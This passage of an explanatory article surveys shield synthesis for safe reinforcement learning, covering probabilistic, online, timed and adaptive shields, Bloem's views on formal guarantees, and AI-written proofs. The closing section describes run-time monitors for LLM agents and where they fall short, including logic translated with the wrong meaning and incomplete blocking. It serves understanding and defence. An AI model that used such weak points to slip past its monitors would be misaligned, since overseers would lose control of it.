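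A shield also does not account for harm beyond its horizon. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a choice between two roads, each 100 steps long. One was safe, and the other was dangerous but gave a higher reward. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40% of its journeys ended in an unsafe state. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent took the safe road, and none of its journeys ended in an unsafe state.

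### What a shield can guarantee about total risk

A shield that accepts some risk cannot in general be both safe and as permissive as possible. Heck and colleagues proved this in May 2026 for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, using a system with only five states.

Suppose a shield must keep the total risk of harm within 50%. A coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2, and in each room it can choose a harmless action or one that certainly causes harm. An agent that would choose harm in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 50%, which is within the limit, while one that would choose harm in both has a total risk of 100%. If the shield blocks an agent that chooses harm in room 1, it may be interfering with one that would have behaved well in room 2. If it allows harm in room 1 and, by the same reasoning, in room 2, it also allows the agent that chooses harm in both. Whether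 the choice is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in the room it never entered, which the shield cannot learn from a longer memory of what has happened.

Heck and colleagues therefore designed shields that give up part of one guarantee. Their *optimistic* shield keeps a running total of the risk that the agent has added by not choosing the safest action:

$$
\text{added risk}=\sum_{k}\Pr(\text{path to } s_k)\,\bigl(r(s_k,a_k)-r(s_k)\bigr)
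$$

Here *r* is the lowest achievable risk without a horizon. Once a choice would push the total above the allowance, the shield permits only the safest actions. In the four-step example, the first risky action adds 6%. A second would add 0.94 × 6%, or 5.6%, and bring the total to 11.6%, above the 10% limit, so the shield allows the risky action only once. The optimistic shield never blocks an agent that is safe overall, but it does not guarantee the limit. In the coin-toss example, it allows harm in both rooms because each choice on its own adds 50%.

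The *pessimistic* shield assumes instead that the agent would have done its worst on every path it did not take. It always keeps the total within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed the same actions as an absolute shield. *Saturated* shields fall between the two. They always respect the limit, and allowing any further policy would break it. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield allows harm only in room 1 and another only in room 2, so someone has to choose between them.

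Heck and colleagues use the agent's behaviour to decide which actions to add to a shield. The shield at first permits only the safest actions, while the method records the actions the agent attempts. The method then adds these actions one at a time, keeping each only if the worst policy the shield would allow still respects the limit. The shield converges towards a saturated one. It may change only between episodes, because an update during an episode could allow an unsafe policy.

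They tested the method on two drone delivery tasks, among others. The figures below are for an agent that ignored safety and for a limit of 20% on total risk:

| Shield | Smaller task: total risk | Actions allowed | Larger task: total risk | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | all | 91% | all |
| Absolute | 0% | 21% | 0% | 16% |
| Per-step limit on risk above the safest action | 24% | all | 14% | 92% |
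| Built while the agent runs | 16% | 54% | 20% | 73% |
| Built from recorded behaviour | 20% | 66% | 20% | 74% |

The per-step shield had no effect in the smaller task. In the larger one it met the limit and allowed more than the new shields, but its construction did not guarantee that it would meet the limit. The new shields can need tens of thousands of recorded choices before they become permissive, and their guarantee requires full knowledge of the MDP. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, also aims at strict guarantees during training. It addresses a problem with earlier methods that gave such guarantees, which often relied on linear programming and did not scale well.

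### Computing risk while the agent moves

The largest Pac-Man shield took more than five hours to compute, mostly for situations the agent would never meet. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), which Bloem co-authored, avoids this by computing the shield while the agent runs. A robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing. In the meantime, the shield builds a small MDP of everything that could happen up to the crossing and for *h* steps beyond it, including all possible moves by other agents. It calculates the risk of each exit before the robot arrives, and can update the result if another agent commits to a direction.

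The test used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the horizon and averaged more than ten seconds near 30 steps. With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded agent never lost through a collision. It won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for the unshielded agent.

The method suits agents that can wait, because its computation time has no upper limit and an agent may reach a crossing before the shield has finished. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the paper, recommends the method where the time between decisions is usually longer than the computation takes. It also tests whether an agent trained with a shield can later do without one. Some of the shields gave the agent a penalty of 100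 points for every blocked action. All the shielded agents did better than the unshielded one during training. In most experiments, though, their final policies were less safe without the shield than those of agents trained without one, even when the shield had given penalties.

### Timed shields

All these shields count time in steps. The three-second rule for the water tank's valve, for example, needed extra states to count the seconds. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) built shields from timed automata. A timed automaton has clocks that run continuously, and its transitions can test and reset them. The tank would need only one clock, which restarts whenever the valve switches, and a rule that the valve may switch again only once the clock shows at least three seconds. Jansen and colleagues say these shields are meant to enforce complex timing behaviour.

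### When the model is unknown

A probabilistic shield needs accurate probabilities, and in most applications nobody knows them beforehand. Pranger and colleagues proposed adaptive shields in 2021 to address this problem. As Könighofer and colleagues describe the method, the system starts with a shield computed in advance from a model that may be wrong or incomplete. While it runs, it estimates the probabilities from what it observes, refines the abstraction where it is too coarse, and periodically computes a new shield from the corrected model.

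In 2022, Tappler and colleagues used automata learning, which infers a finite model from recorded sequences of actions and observations. Brorholt and colleagues describe the approach as iterative, with the model and the shield improving as more data comes in. Engineers do not have to write the abstraction by hand, but an early model is based on little data, so its shield can misjudge actions the agent has seldom tried.

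In an August 2026 paper, Brorholt and colleagues deal with this by giving each probability a range instead of a single value. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Suppose the data put an action's probability of harm between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. As the agent gathers data, the ranges narrow and the robust shield can become less strict.

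A robust shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, in 5% of its steps. The shield gives no protection in those steps, which is a serious drawback if training happens in the real world.

They ran each set-up 100 times in five simulated environments, with a per-step risk limit of 5%. In one environment the agent collected rewards near a gravity well. Without a shield, its final policy ended in an unsafe state in 99% of episodes. With the robust shield the figure was about 4%, but the agent earned less than half as much as one whose shield was computed from the true probabilities. In an aircraft collision test the robust shield did not help. The final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, against 7% without a shield. The agent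 had found a mediocre route early and had little data about the alternatives, so they looked riskier and the shield kept it on that route.

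## What Bloem says formal verification can guarantee, and how far others have taken it

Every shield needs someone to supply a specification and a model. Bloem assesses the resulting guarantees in his 2024 interview with Bettina Könighofer, a long-standing co-author, and in the abstract of a talk. The November 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, goes into more detail, but it has five authors, so its views can't be attributed to Bloem alone.

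### A division of labour

Bloem told Könighofer that his group first saw reactive synthesis as an alternative to programming. A user would write the specification, and a tool would build the system from it. That hope faded, partly because precise specifications are hard to write and partly because the synthesis tools were not very efficient. Bloem now wants to work out which tasks people should program and which they should specify. One candidate for synthesis is synchronizing threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time, because people find it tricky.

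Shielding is his main example of such a division. The learner does "most of the heavy lifting", and the synthesis tool then adds formal guarantees. Könighofer and colleagues explain the reason for this division in the 2025 article. Neural networks can learn excellent approximations of functions that nobody understands well, and they outperform every other method, but they give no guarantees. Deduction from a model performs less well but gives guarantees.

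Bloem makes a bolder claim in the abstract of *Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a talk from his time as head of department between 2018 and 2023. He writes that shields can ensure that a system "works correctly, even if the system has bugs". That is true only if "correctly" means "in line with the safety specification". For example, a shield against collisions would not stop a delivery drone from hovering over its depot and never making a delivery.

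Könighofer and colleagues discuss this gap. A shield can stop the drone from draining its battery on the way, because a drained battery would make arrival impossible. This ensures delivery only under certain assumptions, for example that the agent keeps trying every permitted action from time to time. Without such an assumption, the shield would have to force the drone towards its destination. It is unclear when it should do so, because whenever it steps in, the agent might have got there by itself a little later. One proposal is to assign penalties to both violations and interference and design the shield to balance them.

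### Proofs and their models

Bloem is most explicit about the limits of proof when he talks about hardware security. An attacker with physical access to a chip can sometimes work out a secret key from the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic signals. Bloem's group, working with the security researcher Stefan Mangard, uses formal methods to prove that certain attacks are impossible "within a given model". In his example, the attacker can measure the value on a wire, and the verification tool proves that this value is not correlated with the secret.

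A security proof depends on its model of the attacker, as a common countermeasure shows. Instead of storing a secret bit directly, a chip can store a random bit on one wire and, on another, a bit that is 0 if the secret and the random bit are equal and 1 if they differ. Each wire on its own is equally likely to carry 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so the chip is secure against an attacker who can read only one wire. An attacker who can read both can work out the secret. The proof that the chip is secure against the first attacker is still correct, but it does not apply to the second. Bloem says of his colleagues in security that "they're always thinking beyond the limits of any model we create".

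In response, his group is adding more to the model. Processor manuals describe what each instruction computes, but not what information might leak while it runs. The group is working on "leakage contracts" that specify these possible leaks. Engineers can then prove separately that the processor follows the contract and that the software is secure if the processor does, which is much easier than checking the software against the processor directly. Bloem still regards the security of an entire system, from circuits to compilers and operating systems, as an open question.

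Könighofer and colleagues accept the same limit for shields. A shield can keep the system from reaching any state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If a car's camera software reports a pedestrian as a shadow, the shield will approve actions that it should have blocked. The article contains no remedy for this. A designer could model this mistake as possible, but the shield would then have to treat every shadow as a possible pedestrian, and the car might hardly move.

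The model may also be wrong. If it marks a harmful state as harmless, the shield gives no protection there. Adaptive shields and learned models partly address this, but Könighofer and colleagues still list as open questions how to obtain a reliable world model and how to maintain guarantees when the world changes.

They say more about the other two drawbacks, and suggest two ways to reduce the harm a shield can do to learning. A post-shield can pick a substitute close to the action the agent chose, and a probabilistic shield can relax its threshold as the agent becomes more proficient. They do not discuss the fact that the convergence result holds only for shields with fixed restrictions, so it does not cover a shield that keeps relaxing them.

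The last drawback is the limit on model size. Current methods can handle models with billions of states, but Könighofer and colleagues concede that real applications may need far more. They address this by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, as the Pac-Man models did with the dots. This works well when the danger depends on a few quantities, but it helps less in a crowded street, where every nearby road user matters.

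### Proving a shield with a theorem prover

Könighofer, Bloem and their colleagues credit Nathan Fulton and André Platzer with independently introducing a related method, justified speculative control, in 2018. It uses a theorem prover, a program for building and checking mathematical proofs, and works for systems whose position and speed vary continuously. A safety game, by contrast, needs a finite list of states, so a designer has to divide continuous quantities into steps, as in the 2018 water tank example, which used litres.

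Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the theorem-proving approach with a train that has to stop before a point *e* on the track. Platzer is one of the co-authors. The train is at position *x* and travels at speed *v*. In each control cycle, which lasts at most *T* seconds, it either brakes at rate *B* or accelerates at rate *A*. It may accelerate only if

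$$
x+vT+\tfrac{1}{2}AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\;\le\; e
$$

The terms after *x* are the distance the train covers while accelerating for a full cycle and the distance it then needs to stop. If a train is moving at 20 metres per second, can accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and brake at 1, and the cycle lasts one second, it covers 20.25 metres in the cycle and needs another 210 to stop. The shield therefore lets it accelerate only if at least about 230 metres of track remain.

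To prove the rule safe, an expert has to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and stays true through every cycle. Here the invariant is that full braking from now on would stop the train in time, or *x* + *v*²/2*B* ≤ *e*. One proof covers every speed and every positive value of *A*, *B* and *T*, so nobody has to list states. This takes more human effort than using a game solver, because an expert writes the rule and may have to guide the prover by hand, while the solver works automatically once it has the model. The solver also finds every action that is safe within the model, whereas the expert's rule can be proved safe and still forbid some safe actions.

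Feng and colleagues extend the method to trains whose brakes do not respond exactly as commanded. The actual acceleration is *θu* + *φ*, where *u* is the command and *θ* and *φ* are unknown. The shield starts with cautious bounds on both and tightens them as the train measures its acceleration. For safety, it relies only on the braking rate it can guarantee, which is the lowest plausible *θ* times *B*, minus the highest plausible *φ*. If those bounds are 0.8 and 0.1, the guaranteed rate in the example is 0.7, and the train needs 286 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.9 and the stopping distance falls to 222 metres.

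The method requires that better bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic. It also depends on whether the expert chose the right form for the unknown part. A second version of the example handles a track whose slope varies in an unknown way, but only if the designer can say how quickly the slope's effect may change along the track. Feng and colleagues tested the framework on four case studies. Both research traditions have produced shields that learn about their environment while running, but a person must still specify what might be unknown.

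### Who built on the idea

The shield was a joint invention. Könighofer and colleagues, in their acknowledgments, thank Chao Wang and Robert Könighofer for the inspiration and the first formulation, Rüdiger Ehlers for his contributions to shields for reinforcement learning, and Ufuk Topcu for many ideas. Nils Jansen and Sebastian Junges worked with Bloem on probabilistic shields. Bettina Könighofer has been Bloem's most constant collaborator, and her TU Graz page lists joint papers with him on probabilistic, timed, online and adaptive shields.

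Jansen, Junges and Topcu went on to study agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that tracks every state the agent could be in, given what it has done and observed. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, there will still be one strategy that is safe from every state the agent could then be in. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

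They tested the shield in six small grid worlds, where agents had to reach a goal without running out of fuel, avoid moving robots or intercept an opponent. One set of agents learned with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, for 5,000 episodes. The figures are averages over the six worlds, and an episode can contain at most one violation:

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
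|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the last two rows, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes, and the agents kept learning after its removal began. They ended up safer than agents that had never had a shield, especially if the removal was gradual. In the 2022 experiments on online shielding, by contrast, most agents trained with a shield were less safe once it was removed than agents trained without one. Phasing the shield out probably explains part of the difference, because the agent meets a few dangers while it can still learn from them. Even so, only a permanent shield prevented every violation.

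Without a shield, telling the agent which states it might be in did not make it safe. The shield's effect on learning varied between environments. In one with obstacles, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. In another, the shield raised the share of random runs that reached the goal from 1% to only 8%, and a trained agent gained little because the collisions the shield prevented were very unlikely anyway.

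Shielding several agents has been harder. A central shield can check all the agents' actions together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four robots with five actions each have 625 joint actions at every step. Each agent can instead have its own shield, but that shield must guarantee safety without full information about what the other agents observe and do. Könighofer and colleagues point out that most verification problems of this distributed kind are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve them in every case. Researchers have still built both kinds of shield for restricted settings.

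Most early shields protected agents in computer games. Könighofer and colleagues cite work on a flexible robot arm and on driving near people, and describe such applications as first steps. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) still see obstacles to making realistic robots safer with formal methods. Researchers well beyond Graz have taken up shielding, but mostly in simulations.

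### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers want formal guarantees for much more general AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a world model, which describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Shielding uses similar components but provides no proof about the agent itself. Könighofer and colleagues cite the proposal only to support the point that reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantees. Bloem does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic AI risk or AI regulation.

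The Alignment Forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues against the larger ambition. Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software had no internal bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. By one estimate, about four fifths of the risk of failure in Mars missions comes from sources other than software. The post concludes that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

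The post also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years, but in 2022 the leading simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. A reader objected that the proposals involve something narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, who wrote one of the criticized papers with Max Tegmark, replied in the discussion that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified.

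Bloem had already accepted the critic's main point, that a proof is about a model. The objection therefore weakens promises of real-world safety more than it weakens shields, whose guarantee is already conditional. But it also shows where shields would be hard to use, since someone first has to define the unsafe states. An engineer can do this for a train or a drone with a few measurements. It is harder for the post's example of a chatbot answer that might serve as disinformation, because the harm depends on who uses the answer and how.

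### When AI writes the proofs

Since Bloem gave his interview, AI has removed much of the labour that made formal methods expensive. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the software behind the Signal messenger, down to the machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a small proof-checking program verified. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor.

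Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes similar work on 123 open-source libraries, done with the company Theorem. The AI model Claude also found bugs in them that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs show that programs will not crash, but they cover only 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modelled processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

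These results make Bloem's complaint about inefficient tools out of date, at least for software, but they support what he says about models. Software is easier to verify because engineers build processors to follow a published description, while a drone's surroundings have none. Much of the new effort is therefore going into software, including software that runs AI. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) presents Keystone, a project that aims to prove the correctness of the programs that serve language models to users. A proof could establish, for example, that customers who share a chip stay isolated from each other, but not that the language model's answers are safe. ARIA, a British research funder, supports the project through its Safeguarded AI programme. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification ninth in importance on its agenda, with a similar expectation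 that it can secure many vulnerable components but cannot remove every risk.

Some researchers are more ambitious. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming-language conference PLDI, rejected the view that formal methods cannot scale to frontier AI systems and promised certificates for properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations.

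For language models that act as agents, the closest equivalent to a shield is a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that run-time monitoring is the most mature formal approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. Its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead, whereas a safety game covers all later moves. The specification is a weak point here too. When software translates plain-language rules into logic, the formulas are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them gives false assurance. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in safely completed tasks. The 2015 bus arbiter showed a milder form of this problem, in which the shield stopped an illegal transfer and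 the bus then sat idle.
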